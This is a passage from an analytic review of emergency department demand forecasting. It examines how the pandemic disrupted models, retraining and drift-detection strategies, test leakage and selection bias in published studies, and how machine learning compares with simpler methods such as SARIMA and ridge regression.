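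The network adjusted fast, but before the lockdown its forecasts of arrivals were less accurate than ARIMA's. Over the ten months, its RMSE for arrivals was 7.6 patients an hour, against 7.1 for ARIMA. It did better than ARIMA on the other three measures, including the number of patients in the department, but only by 2% to 7%.

Recovery took longer at the four American EDs in *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume*, where researchers forecast monthly totals. The pandemic raised the average error from 3.9% to 15.2%, and it was still 6.5% in the 14 months from March 2022. The children's ED did worst, with errors of 6.4%, 25.2% and 12.3% in the same three periods. However, the pre-pandemic errors may be too low. Three of the four methods needed 24 months of history, but the data began in March 2018, so the researchers didn't have enough history to forecast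 those months unless they had older counts. Some of the early "forecasts" may have been for months that the methods had already used.

### Searches, foot traffic and alert levels

In their second Auckland paper, Susnjak and Maddigan tried to help the models adjust by adding inputs that change quickly. They forecast seven days ahead, retrained the models every week on up to five years of data, and repeated this 286 times from January 2017 to July 2022. The new inputs were:

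- the COVID-19 alert level, or its later "traffic light" equivalent;
- Google searches for "flu", "headache", "sick", "chest pain" and "cough", combined into one measure;
- the number of pedestrians passing about 20 cameras in central Auckland;
- the share of people reporting a fever or cough in a weekly national survey, available from 2018;
- the "feels like" temperature.

COVID-19 case counts were not among them.

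Together, the new inputs cut Voting's error from 9.7% to 9.0% at Smales Farm and from 13.5% to 13.1% at Northcross. That is about one patient a day at the larger clinic and a quarter of a patient at the smaller one. The researchers did not test the inputs one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. They ranked them using SHAP, which measures how much a model relies on an input but not how much accuracy would fall without it. The count from seven days earlier ranked first, and the alert level ranked high in 2021.

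Foot traffic may have helped partly because it gives the models another indicator of the day of the week. It peaks in midweek, when the clinics are quietest, and falls at weekends, when they are busiest.

Even these small gains may be overstated. Susnjak and Maddigan don't state whether they used the latest pedestrian count available when each forecast was due or the count from the day being forecast. Using the same-day count would be leakage, because a clinic forecasting demand for next Sunday doesn't know how many people will walk through the city that day.

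| Error of seven-day forecasts | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smales Farm, Voting | 8.4% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Smales Farm, weighted mean | 10.0% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Northcross, Voting | 11.5% | 12.6% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Northcross, weighted mean | 12.2% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 17.3% | 16.4% | 13.4% |

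The researchers credit the new inputs with helping the models adapt after 2020. But the weighted mean, which uses none of these inputs, also recovered. By 2022 it was as accurate as Voting at Smales Farm and more accurate at Northcross.

The shorter horizon probably reduced error more than the new inputs did. In 2021, Voting's error at Smales Farm was 8.9% for seven-day forecasts and 12.7% for the 91-day forecasts in the other paper. In 2017–2019, the two differed by only about one percentage point. Recent counts improve forecasts much more when demand is unstable, but a manager who has to set a roster three months ahead can't use them.

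### Did demand settle into a new pattern?

Studies from after 2022 suggest that the mix of patients changed, but they disagree on the level of demand. *Emergency Department Overcrowding Despite Lower Post-Pandemic Volumes* (2026) compares four Italian emergency departments in 2019 and 2024. Adjusted visits were 5.5% lower in 2024, mainly because fewer people came during the day or with low-priority problems. Yet the typical number of patients in the department was 8% higher, because patients stayed longer. A model that used arrivals to forecast occupancy would have needed refitting to reflect the longer stays. By contrast, *Changes in urgent and emergency care activity associated with COVID-19 lockdowns* (2024) reports a small rise in attendances in the East of England after the lockdowns.

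In Mallorca, Crisafulli and colleagues trained random forests on pre-pandemic data and tested them on 2022 data without retraining. Errors rose considerably for every shift except the night shift. The team describes the pandemic's effect as permanent, but one year of later data is too little to establish that.

*Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model that forecasts weekly hospitalizations in Taiwan. Its error was 6% on the training data and 17% in the last weeks of 2024. The researchers attribute the increase largely to continuing change after the pandemic, but it is weak evidence of drift because a model overfitted to its training data would show the same gap in a stable year.

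The best evidence for a new, stable pattern comes from Perth Children's Hospital. Williams and colleagues built a model that forecasts how many beds will be needed by adding up patients' chances of admission, estimated at triage. They trained one version on the year to June 2019 and never updated it. Its error rose from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when it forecast too few beds and the hospital admitted about 38 patients a day from the ED. A version retrained every week had an error of 1.8 in 2024, lower than its 2.5 in 2019. Admissions were therefore still predictable, but not from the old data. Arrivals had also become less variable. Their variance fell from 6.7 times their mean in the third quarter of 2021 to about 2.2 times in early 2024, close to the late-2019 figure.

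These bed errors look too small to be typical daily misses, although the paper defines them that way. The weekly model's squared error averaged 0.113 per patient. With 187 patients a day and independent errors, the typical daily miss should be about:

0.8 × √(187 × 0.113) = 3.7 beds

The reported average error is 2.6, and one quarter's figure is 1.3. The researchers probably averaged the errors over each week before dropping the minus signs, so overestimates and underestimates partly canceled. If so, the figures are a poor measure of accuracy on a single day and shouldn't be compared with the London system's MAE of 4.0, although the paper makes that comparison. They are still useful for detecting drift, because a lasting bias doesn't cancel.

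The model's ranking of patients hardly revealed the problem. Without retraining, its AUROC slipped from 0.85 to 0.80 while its bed error almost quadrupled.

### Retraining on a moving window

To retrain on a moving window, a hospital adds the newest month of data, drops the oldest and fits the model again. Before using the new version, it can check it on recent weeks that it held back from training. The table gives the average bed error at Perth Children's Hospital over five years.

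| Retraining | Bed error |
|---|---|
| Every week | 2.6 |
| Every month | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 3.5 |
| Every year | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 5.9 |
| Never | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. Longer intervals generally did worse, though not in strict order, probably because results depend on whether retraining falls just before or just after a change. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since one retraining took about five minutes on powerful hardware.

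Retraining helped less at the Perth general hospital. It cut the bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5, but the error still rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all past data there, and they point out that older records can then outweigh a recent shift. With six years of old data and six months of new, only one record in 13 reflects the new pattern.

A short training window drops old disruptions but also loses useful history. Huang and colleagues retrained their Florida models every week on the previous 365 days. Each day of the 2020 disruption therefore left the training data after a year, but the data never included more than one Christmas at a time. The best window length also depends on the method. For daily asthma admissions in 2023, ARIMA did best with four years of history and Prophet with seven, according to *Formulating and evaluating time series algorithms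 to forecast daily asthma hospital admissions* (2025).

### Giving recent data more weight

Exponential smoothing keeps all the old data but lets its influence fade:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α (alpha) sets how quickly the forecast adjusts. If demand falls by 30 patients and the model updates once a week, its forecast is still 30 × (1 − α)⁵ too high after five weeks of low counts. When demand is stable, a larger α makes the forecast follow chance variation more closely. If the counts vary randomly with variance v, the variance of the forecast error is 2v ÷ (2 − α).

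| α | Still too high after five weeks | Typical error above the noise floor in stable times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.7 patients | 3% |
| 0.3 | 5.0 patients | 8% |
| 1 (last week's count) | 0 | 41% |

A hospital can't choose the best α in advance without knowing whether a break is coming. It could run a slow and a fast version side by side and switch when their forecasts differ for a long time.

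### Dropping or flagging the break

Another remedy is to keep abnormal counts out of the training data. *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* replaced an Australian hospital's counts from the COVID-19 period with synthetic ones, made by adding random variation to a model's estimates. This prevents the abnormal counts from distorting forecasts a year later, but any test should use only real counts, since synthetic ones are easier to forecast. In Craiova, Sas and colleagues used only data from January 2025 onward, which left them with 16 months, and they ran Prophet without a yearly pattern.

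Failing to correct for the pandemic's disruption of visit patterns can bias long-range plans. *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability* (2026) concludes that staffing projections based on pandemic-era visits underestimate demand for emergency physicians.

Flagging keeps the real counts and adds a column that marks the lockdown days. The model can then estimate the lockdown's effect separately and forecast normal demand once the flag is off. A model that uses last year's count also needs a flag showing whether that count came from a lockdown, as the count of 70 used in week 53 of the invented example did. For a lasting change, an analyst can fit separate trends before and after it, as Alkhatib, Aylin and colleagues (2025) did for weekly ED attendance in northwest London in *Shifting patterns in emergency department attendance*.

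### Alarms on forecast error

A hospital can also monitor its forecast errors and retrain the model when they pass a limit. Recording whether each forecast was too high or too low makes drift easier to detect. Suppose a clinic's daily errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 patients, which gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 8.0. If demand drifts until forecasts are 5 patients too high on average, the average signed error rises from 0 to 5, but the MAE rises only to 9.0, which could easily be mistaken for a bad month.

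With independent errors, the average over n days has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √n. A limit of three standard deviations rarely causes a false alarm:

- For a 7-day average, the limit is 11.3 patients. A sudden fall of 30 would typically set off the alarm on the third day.
- For a 56-day average, the limit is 4.0 patients. A lasting bias of 5 would typically set it off after about six and a half weeks, and the 7-day alarm would usually miss it.

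Real errors tend to run in the same direction for several days, so a clinic should set wider limits based on its own records. The children's hospital researchers suggest combining an error limit with retraining at least once a month, but did not test this. If the alarm sounds on the third day of a lockdown, a model retrained immediately has only three days of the new pattern to learn from. Until more data arrive, a manager may get better forecasts by subtracting the average recent error.

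## How can a test make a model look better than it is?

A sudden change in demand can make forecasts wrong for weeks, but researchers may miss those errors if they test a model on days picked at random from the record. The model will have already learned the new level of demand from the days around each test day. Researchers can also inflate a model's score by giving it information that a real forecaster would not have, or by trying so many models that one scores well by luck.

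### Four tests of the same model

Suppose a clinic averages 100 patients a day for two and a half years. On 1 July of the third year a nearby family practice closes, and the average rises at once to 120. Apart from that, daily counts vary only by chance. The model is a decision tree with the date as its only input. It can find a change of level once its training data include one, and it then assumes that the latest level will last. Researchers could test it on July to December in four ways:

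- In shuffled cross-validation, they divide all the days at random into ten groups, train the model on nine groups and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested every day.
- With a single hold-out period, they train the model on data up to 30 June and forecast the next six months without retraining it.
- In a rolling-origin test, they forecast July, add July's counts to the training data, retrain the model, forecast August and so on.
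- In a live test, they save each month's forecast before the month begins. Suppose the clinic takes a month to finalize its counts, so July's arrive only in time for the September forecast.

| Test | Latest data behind the forecast for 15 October | MAE, July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | Most days up to 31 December | 8.8 |
| Single hold-out | 30 June | 20.3 |
| Rolling-origin | 30 September | 10.7 |
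| Forecast saved in advance | 31 August | 12.6 |

The model misses by 20.3 patients on average while it still forecasts 100, and by 8.8, the noise floor, once it forecasts 120. The rolling-origin test includes one month with the larger error and five with the smaller, so the model's MAE is (20.3 + 5 × 8.8) ÷ 6 = 10.7. The shuffled test has no month with the larger error, because the training data for a day such as 15 October probably include 14 and 16 October and about nine-tenths of the other days since the practice closed. The shuffled test therefore measures how well the model fills gaps in old records, which managers don't need it to do.

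The hold-out result is accurate for a clinic that never retrains its model but understates accuracy for one that retrains monthly. A rolling-origin test comes closer to real use if the researchers copy the clinic's forecast horizon and retraining schedule, but it usually assumes that final counts are available immediately. Saving forecasts in advance removes that assumption and prevents anyone from adjusting the model after seeing the outcome, but testing a year of forecasts this way takes a year.

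Researchers have used time-ordered tests on emergency department forecasts for many years. Erkamp, van Dalen and de Vries (2021), in *Predicting emergency department visits in a large teaching hospital*, trained their models on data from June 2016 to the end of 2018 and held out all of 2019, so the test covered every season. Marcilio and colleagues (2013) ran a short rolling-origin test in São Paulo. They forecast October 2010, added October's counts to the training data, re-estimated the models and did the same for November and December.

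*Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals* reviews 33 studies, and its findings suggest that many papers describe their tests poorly. About 70% split their data into training and test sets, and only a third of those gave the proportions. One 2014 study had no separate test data. Its neural network had an adjusted R² of 0.957, which shows how well the network fitted the days it was trained on but is weak evidence of how well it would forecast new ones.

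### Information from the future

A time-ordered split does not prevent leakage through the model's inputs. For example, a rolling average can include the target day, as seems to have happened in the simulated-hospital study by Huang and colleagues. The usual remedy is to shift the average back by one day, which is enough for a forecast of tomorrow but not for longer horizons. If a clinic forecasts next Sunday's arrivals this Sunday night, the newest count in the average must be seven days older than the target. An average shifted by only one day would end on Saturday and include six days that haven't happened yet.

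A more common problem is that researchers usually test their models with the temperatures that weather stations later recorded, while a hospital would have only a forecast. Di Domenico, Wohlfender and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting tool of hospital demand during heat periods*, compared the two at a large ED in Bern, Switzerland, for the summer of 2022. The errors were similar with recorded and forecast temperatures, provided that the forecasts were close to the recorded values.

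This is because the temperature effect is small. In the Bern model, a mean temperature of around 25 °C instead of 15 °C added about six visits a day, or 3%. At that rate, a 2 °C error in the temperature forecast would change the expected daily count by only about one patient.

Similarly, *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that using forecast instead of actual temperatures made electricity demand forecasts at most 1.7% less accurate.

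If an input adds little accuracy, leaking it can't make a model look much better. According to *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance*, Marcilio and colleagues found that temperature did not improve their forecasts, and Erkamp and colleagues found almost no difference between models with and without weather. In Mallorca, Crisafulli and colleagues avoided the leak by using the weather forecast issued the day before. Adding that forecast changed the random forest's symmetric percentage error from 9.0% to 9.2% for the morning shift and from 10.3% to 10.0% for the afternoon shift, and neither difference was statistically significant.

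Leaked policy settings could matter more, because a lockdown can cut arrivals by a third overnight. The alert levels in the Auckland study may be an example, though they seem to have affected the scores only modestly.

A test can also make a model look better by using records that staff completed after the forecast was due, which is harder to detect. Suppose a clinic's database shows 95 arrivals for Sunday on Monday morning, because staff have yet to enter five patients. A researcher who downloads the data a year later will find 100. If the model's forecast rises by half a patient for each extra arrival the day before, it will forecast 2.5 fewer patients for Monday in daily use than in the researcher's test. The problem is likely to be worse for inputs such as final diagnoses, which hospitals often code after patients leave. A hospital can prevent it by saving a copy of the data each time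 a forecast is due and testing the model on those copies. Nobody seems to know how much late records inflate the published accuracy of ED forecasts.

Tuning a model on the test period is also leakage, even though no single input contains the answer. A researcher who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the lowest test error has fitted the model to the test data. Crisafulli and colleagues avoided this by training on data up to February 2018, choosing settings such as the number of trees on the following 12 months, and testing on the 12 months after that.

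### How large is the effect?

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured one kind of leakage. An LSTM learns from short overlapping stretches of a series, called windows, each followed by the value to predict. If researchers cut the whole series into windows before dividing them into training and test sets, some days will be in both.

Albelali and Ahmed tested an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperature records, dividing the records into windows before separating training from test data in some runs and afterwards in others. In ten-fold cross-validation, creating the windows first lowered the RMSE from 2.89 to 2.30 at the longest lag tested, a false improvement of 20.5%. With a single split into earlier and later days, the effect was mostly below 5%, probably because the training and test data meet at only one point.

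Their results also give a rough idea of the effect of shuffling. With an 80/20 split and the same amount of training, the RMSE was 8% lower for a random split (1.63) than for a time-ordered one (1.78). Part of this difference may be due to the test days, since the time-ordered test used only the end of the record. Temperature also changes more smoothly than patient counts, so it is probably easier to predict from neighboring days.

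The same fault can affect standard test data. *TabReD* (2024) criticizes a widely used set of 17,379 hourly bike-hire counts from Washington because its random split lets a model learn from hours close to the one it must predict. The data could have been split by time, but the benchmark did not include such a split.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 test designs on 62 real series from various fields. The researchers used each design on the first 70% of a series to estimate a model's error, then checked the estimate against the actual error on the last 30%. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while time-ordered tests tended to overestimate it, perhaps because they train the model on less data than the final version gets.

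None of this gives a correction factor for hospitals. Researchers could get one by testing the same ED model on shuffled and time-ordered data, but few such tests seem to exist.

### When cross-validation is reasonable

Time-ordered tests leave the earliest data untested, and a single hold-out period may be unusually easy or hard to forecast. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) describes a trade-off between having enough training data, testing on enough of the record and keeping to time order.

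Cerqueira and colleagues found that the best test design depended on whether a series was stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and the links between its successive values stay the same over time. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates on average for the 31 stationary series. For the other 31, it was among the worst methods, and time-ordered hold-out tests were best.

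Shuffling can also be justified mathematically. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, cites a proof by Bergmeir and colleagues (2018) that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which use only a series' own past values. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to statistical software, gives the main condition, which is that the model's errors must be uncorrelated. Training on the days around a test day then gives the model no information about that day's error.

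The invented clinic does not meet this condition, because after the practice closes, a model that still forecasts 100 patients is about 20 too low every day, which makes its errors strongly correlated. ED models also often use the calendar, a trend or the weather, so they are not purely autoregressive.

A common compromise is to test on whole weeks or months and drop the days next to each test block from the training data. This removes near-copies of the test days, but the model can still learn about a lasting change from later months. If researchers trained the invented clinic's model on every month except October and then tested it on October, the model would already have learned the new level from November and December.

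The Bern team had good reason to use cross-validation, because very hot days are rare and one test summer contained too few of them to show whether temperature helped. The team tested the model on each summer from 2014 to 2022 in turn, training it on all the others. The forecasts for 2015 therefore came from a model trained partly on 2016 to 2022, which may make their errors too small. But the team was comparing models with and without temperature, and both had this advantage. Such a comparison can be more trustworthy than either model's error alone.

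Shi and colleagues complain that most studies skip cross-validation. That criticism is fair when a study uses one short test period instead, but shuffled cross-validation can be a worse test than holding out the final year of data.

### Picking the best of twelve

Even in a fair test, the best of many models owes part of its score to luck, and a short test leaves more room for it. Suppose 12 models all have a true MAE of 10 patients, and chance in the test moves each score by a typical (root mean square) 0.3. The lowest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so:

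expected best score = 10 − 1.63 × 0.3 = 9.5

The models are equally good, but the winner appears 5% better than it is. On a new test period, its expected MAE is again 10.

Noise of 0.3 patients is quite low. If daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an MAE of 10, the size of each day's error has a standard deviation of about 7.6 patients. The noise in the average over n days is then 7.6 ÷ √n, which falls to 0.3 after about 21 months of testing.

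The last column assumes that the models share 90% of the variance in their scores, because they face the same days.

| Length of test | Noise in each MAE | Best of 12, independent noise | Best of 12, mostly shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 91 days | 0.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| One year | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 21 months | 0.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The last column is probably more realistic for hospital models. There, a year-long test exaggerates the winner's accuracy by only about 2%, but a two-week test can still exaggerate it by 10%. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one period and reporting its error on a later one.

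Crisafulli and colleagues chose each model's settings using data from outside the test year, but they made the final choice of algorithm and inputs by comparing results on the test year. The resulting bias is probably small, because they preferred a simpler model whenever its accuracy was not significantly worse.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test helps to judge whether one model's lead over another could be luck. For each day, the researcher subtracts the size of model B's miss from the size of model A's. (Some researchers use squared or percentage errors instead.)

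d = size of A's miss − size of B's miss

DM = average of d ÷ standard error of that average

A DM value above about 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose B's misses are 0.5 patients smaller on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 4. Over 100 days the standard error is 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 and DM is 1.25, so the lead could easily be luck. Over 400 days the standard error is 0.2 and DM is 2.5, which is significant.

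This calculation treats each day as independent evidence. If one model stays ahead for weeks at a time, 400 days provide less evidence than 400 independent days would. If the correlation between daily differences is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each further day apart, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large and DM falls to 1.4. Researchers should therefore use a version of the test that allows for correlated differences.

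Researchers also need to allow for the number of tests they run. Crisafulli and colleagues ran 243 Diebold–Mariano comparisons. At the 5% level, about 12 would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.02%.

A threshold this strict can miss real differences. The team describes models that pass as having "equal predictive accuracy", but the results show only that the team found no clear difference between them.

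The test also does not detect leakage. A model that uses tomorrow's count as an input would beat a model without that information by a highly significant margin.

### The test at 11 emergency departments

Porto and Fogliatto kept the days in time order, although their name for the method, five-fold cross-validation, could suggest that they shuffled them. They trained each model on earlier days and tested it on the next 7 or 45, then added the days just tested to the training data.

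The paper describes its seven-day test as a 97%/3% split and its 45-day test as an 80%/20% split. Each dataset covers 1,096 days, so 3% is about five weeks and 20% is about five periods of 45 days. The seven-day scores therefore probably come from the last five weeks of 2016, including Christmas, and the 45-day scores from late May to the end of that year. This difference in test dates may be why XGBoost's error at one Dutch ED was 8.5% at seven days but only 7.1% at 45 days.

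Two other choices may have made the forecasts look better:

- The inputs included the minimum, mean and maximum temperature "of the arrival day". No hospital knows those 45 days ahead, or even seven. The results from Bern suggest that the benefit was small, but Bern's model covered only summer.
- Porto and Fogliatto selected the inputs with a random forest trained on "the complete dataset". If that included the test days, information about them influenced which inputs the models received. The phrase could also mean the complete list of 34 inputs, and only the code could settle the question.

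The number of seconds since the start of 2014 was among the most important inputs. In a shuffled test, the models could have used it to look up the level of demand around each test day, as in the invented clinic. The time-ordered test prevented this, so keeping the days in order was particularly important here.

### Eleven months in Madinah

*Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* describes a more careful test than many, at an ED in Madinah, Saudi Arabia. The researchers trained six models on hourly arrivals from 1 January to 16 November 2024 and tested them on the following 14 days. They also checked by computer that none of the 183 inputs used data from the hour being forecast or later.

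The best model, ridge regression, had an MAE of 3.75 patients an hour, 23% lower than the 4.89 from reusing the count from the same hour of the previous week. An average of 17.1 patients arrived each hour during the test, so random variation alone would produce an MAE of about 3.3, which left little room for improvement.

The inputs included the counts from each of the three previous hours, so the test measured the accuracy of 336 forecasts, each made one hour ahead. It did not measure how well a manager could forecast those hours two weeks earlier, when setting the roster.

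The researchers used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare all 15 pairs of models. Ridge regression beat LightGBM with a p-value of 0.028, which they call marginally significant. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0033, so this lead could well be due to chance. Ridge's lead over the previous week's count, with a p-value below 0.001, would still be significant after the correction. The researchers warn that a 14-day test may miss differences of less than 0.10 to 0.15 patients an hour.

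To check whether the fortnight was typical, the researchers also retrained ridge regression and LightGBM and tested them on September, October and November separately. Ridge's MAE ranged from 3.32 to 3.79. November contains the original fortnight, although the researchers call these test periods independent. They also kept the settings they had tuned on data up to 16 November, so September and October had already influenced the models. This probably made little difference for ridge regression, which has only one setting to tune.

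A model can learn a good deal about hourly and weekday patterns from 11 months of data, because they recur many times, but almost nothing about seasons. December is missing, and most of January dropped out of the training data because the models needed 30 days of history before their first forecast. Every other month occurs once, so a model cannot distinguish a seasonal rise from steady growth or a one-off event. Arrivals in the test fortnight were 30% above the average for the whole record, and any of the three could be the reason.

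The month and the day of the year were nevertheless among the most influential inputs. These may have helped the model follow gradual changes within 2024, but they could mislead it in 2025. Ramadan and the Hajj pilgrimage move about 11 days earlier each year, so a model that links extra patients to a date in June would predict them at the wrong time. The researchers acknowledge that 11 months of data may not capture the effects of Hajj or winter infections. Training on one year and testing on the next would require at least two full years of data, and estimating how much the seasons vary would require several more.

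### What reporting standards ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models in health care, including those that use machine learning. Researchers who follow it should explain how they split their data between building and evaluating a model, how they tuned the model, and how and when they measured each input. They should also state whether a protocol, the data and the code are available.

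The checklist is meant for predictions about individual patients, so it suits models that estimate each patient's chance of admission better than forecasts of daily arrivals. For arrival forecasts, a reader also needs to know how far ahead each forecast was made, the time of the latest data it used, and how many models were tried.

Following the checklist makes a test's faults easier to find. Porto and Fogliatto's temperature leak, for example, is visible only because their list of inputs states which day's temperature they used. But following the checklist does not make a test sound, since researchers can truthfully report that they shuffled the days.

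## Does machine learning beat simpler methods on the same data?

Comparing methods on the same days at the same hospital rules out site and period as reasons one did better. In such comparisons, machine learning has mostly been about as accurate as simpler methods at forecasting arrivals. Its clearest advantage was in forecasting the number of patients in the department, but the benchmark it outperformed had very little data.

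Researchers differ on which methods count as machine learning. Ridge regression, which had the lowest error in Madinah, fits a linear equation, but the team there counted it as machine learning. Here, simpler methods include linear regression and classical methods such as SARIMA, and machine learning means tree-based models and neural networks.

### Eight years in Tampa

Huang and colleagues used data from 3,202 consecutive days, from 27 March 2017 to 31 December 2025, at a 20-bed ED. Each week they retrained five models on the previous 365 days and forecast the next seven. The tree models used the calendar, public holidays, counts from one to 30 days earlier, and summaries of those counts such as moving averages.

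| Model | MAE | RMSE | Days within 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 9.60 | 12.76 | 90.3% |
| XGBoost | 9.61 | 12.63 | 90.4% |
| LightGBM | 9.64 | 12.68 | 90.6% |
| ARIMA | 10.54 | 13.85 | 87.4% |
| LSTM | 12.01 | 15.83 | 83.3% |

Each of the top three models leads on one measure. In Diebold–Mariano tests, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than ARIMA and the LSTM (p < 0.001 for both), but not significantly different from SARIMA (p = 0.94) or LightGBM (p = 0.60).

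XGBoost and SARIMA tied in a test long enough that it would probably have detected even a small difference. XGBoost beat ARIMA by 0.93 patients a day with a test statistic of 6.09, so the standard error was about 0.15. If the comparison with SARIMA was about as noisy, a lead of 0.3 patients a day, or 3%, would have been significant. SARIMA beat ARIMA by 0.94 patients a day, and the main difference between those two models is that SARIMA includes a seasonal pattern.

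The paper's discussion nevertheless reports "statistically validated but modest performance gains" for XGBoost and LightGBM. Those gains hold only against ARIMA and the LSTM.

The reported 453 test weeks can't be right if every forecast had a full year of training data. The data cover 3,202 days, and the 2,837 days left after the first 365 make only 405 full weeks. The figure of 453 may come from setting aside only the 30 days of history that the inputs needed, since (3,202 − 30) ÷ 7 = 453.1.

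The published confidence intervals suggest that the scores themselves come from 405 weeks. For SARIMA:

standard deviation of the daily misses = √(RMSE² − MAE²) = √(12.76² − 9.60²) = 8.4

half-width of the 95% interval = 1.96 × 8.4 ÷ √n

The published interval of 9.29 to 9.91 has a half-width of 0.31, which matches a calculation using 2,835 days (405 weeks), whereas 3,171 days (453 weeks) would give 0.29. The other four models' intervals also fit 405 weeks, so probably only the reported count is wrong. The intervals are still likely to be too narrow, because this calculation treats each day's error as independent.

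Two omissions matter more. The study has no naive baseline, so it ranks five models without showing how much any of them improves on using last week's count as the forecast. The tree models also use the previous day's count as an input, and the study doesn't explain where that came from for days two to seven of each forecast, when the count did not yet exist. If the researchers used the real counts, the tree models only tied despite having information that would be unavailable in a real forecast.

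The LSTM's poor result is easier to explain, because it had little training data for its size. Each training example was 30 days of data followed by the seven days to forecast. A year contains only 329 such examples, nearly all overlapping, while the network's two layers, of 64 and 32 units, have more than 29,000 weights.

### London, Madinah and Palma

An older comparison had a similar result. In *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting applied to demand* (2021), Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues forecast two years of arrivals at two London EDs, using earlier counts, the calendar, weather, local events and searches for "flu". One day ahead, linear regression had an MAE of 14.27 patients at St Mary's and 10.59 at Charing Cross, compared with 14.33 and 10.63 for gradient boosting. Seven days ahead, the best tree models were about 2% more accurate than the best linear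 ones at both hospitals. The researchers did not test these differences for significance.

Tuning mattered more than the choice of model. Across five rules for choosing a model's settings, boosting's one-day MAE ranged from 14.3 to 16.0 patients at St Mary's and from 10.7 to 12.5 at Charing Cross. The MAE of linear regression, which has almost nothing to tune, varied by less than 0.2 patients. A hospital that tuned boosting badly would therefore have lost far more accuracy than it could have gained by choosing boosting.

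The hourly test in Madinah helps separate the value of better inputs from that of a more complex model. According to *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, ridge regression had an MAE of 3.75 patients. Two neural networks with the same 183 inputs had MAEs of 3.80 and 3.85, neither significantly different from ridge, and LightGBM had an MAE of 3.94. Exponential smoothing, which used only the raw counts and a 24-hour pattern, had an MAE of 4.21, significantly worse than all four.

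Most of ridge's advantage came from its inputs. When the researchers removed earlier counts from the same time of day, its MAE rose to 4.71, worse than exponential smoothing's. With only the 50 most important inputs, its MAE was still 3.79.

In Palma, Crisafulli and colleagues found that SARIMA, the simpler method, had a lower symmetric percentage error than a random forest. The random forest used the calendar and population data but no recent patient counts.

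| Shift | SARIMA, 1 day ahead | SARIMA, 7 days | SARIMA, 28 days | Random forest, any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Afternoon | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Night | 10.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 12.1% |

At seven days, SARIMA's lead was significant only for the morning shift. At 14 days, the team found no significant difference on any shift. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the random forest because its training data ended in February 2018, a year before the test began, while SARIMA was fitted to the 365 days before each target date. Arrivals were growing steadily, and a random forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data.

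Adding the calendar and population inputs made SARIMA's forecasts much worse. Its seven-day error for the morning shift rose from 7.8% to 12.0%, and its 28-day error for the night shift reached 64%. The researchers blame overfitting. This is probably because the day number, the day of the year and the resident population all rise together for most of a one-year training window. Their effects are therefore hard to separate, and small mistakes in the weights cause larger errors in forecasts further ahead.

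### Occupancy in Tampere

Machine learning's best result comes from a large emergency department in Tampere, Finland, that treats about 100,000 patients a year. In *Forecasting emergency department occupancy with advanced machine learning models and multivariable input* (2023), Tuominen, Pulkkinen and colleagues forecast the number of patients in the department for each of the next 24 hours, repeating the forecast every midnight for a year. LightGBM's mean absolute error was 15% lower than ARIMA's and about 30% lower than a naive seasonal rule's.

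The margins of 9% and 11% that later papers quote come from a preprint of the same work, *Forecasting Emergency Department Crowding with Advanced Machine Learning Models and Multivariable Input* (2023). Both versions used essentially the same test year.

| Model | MAE in preprint | Gain over ARIMA | MAE in journal | Gain over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, all inputs | 7.69 | 2% | 6.63 | 15% |
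| LightGBM, past occupancy only | 7.10 | 9% | 6.66 | 14% |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 6.98 | 11% | 6.98 | 10% |
| ARIMA | 7.82 | | 7.78 | |

Between the preprint and the journal version, the same method's lead on the same hospital's data grew from 2%, which was not significant, to 15%. In the preprint, the researchers trained the models once, on 2017 data. For the journal version, they retrained them every month on the latest 12,840 hours (nearly 18 months) of data. They also changed which inputs they used and how they filled in missing data on hospital beds, so retraining may not account for the whole improvement.

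LightGBM's 15% lead is too large to be luck. The significance test treated each hourly error as independent, but even if each day's 24 errors counted as one observation, the lead would be about three standard errors. The journal's editor-in-chief also reproduced the results, which is rare in this field.

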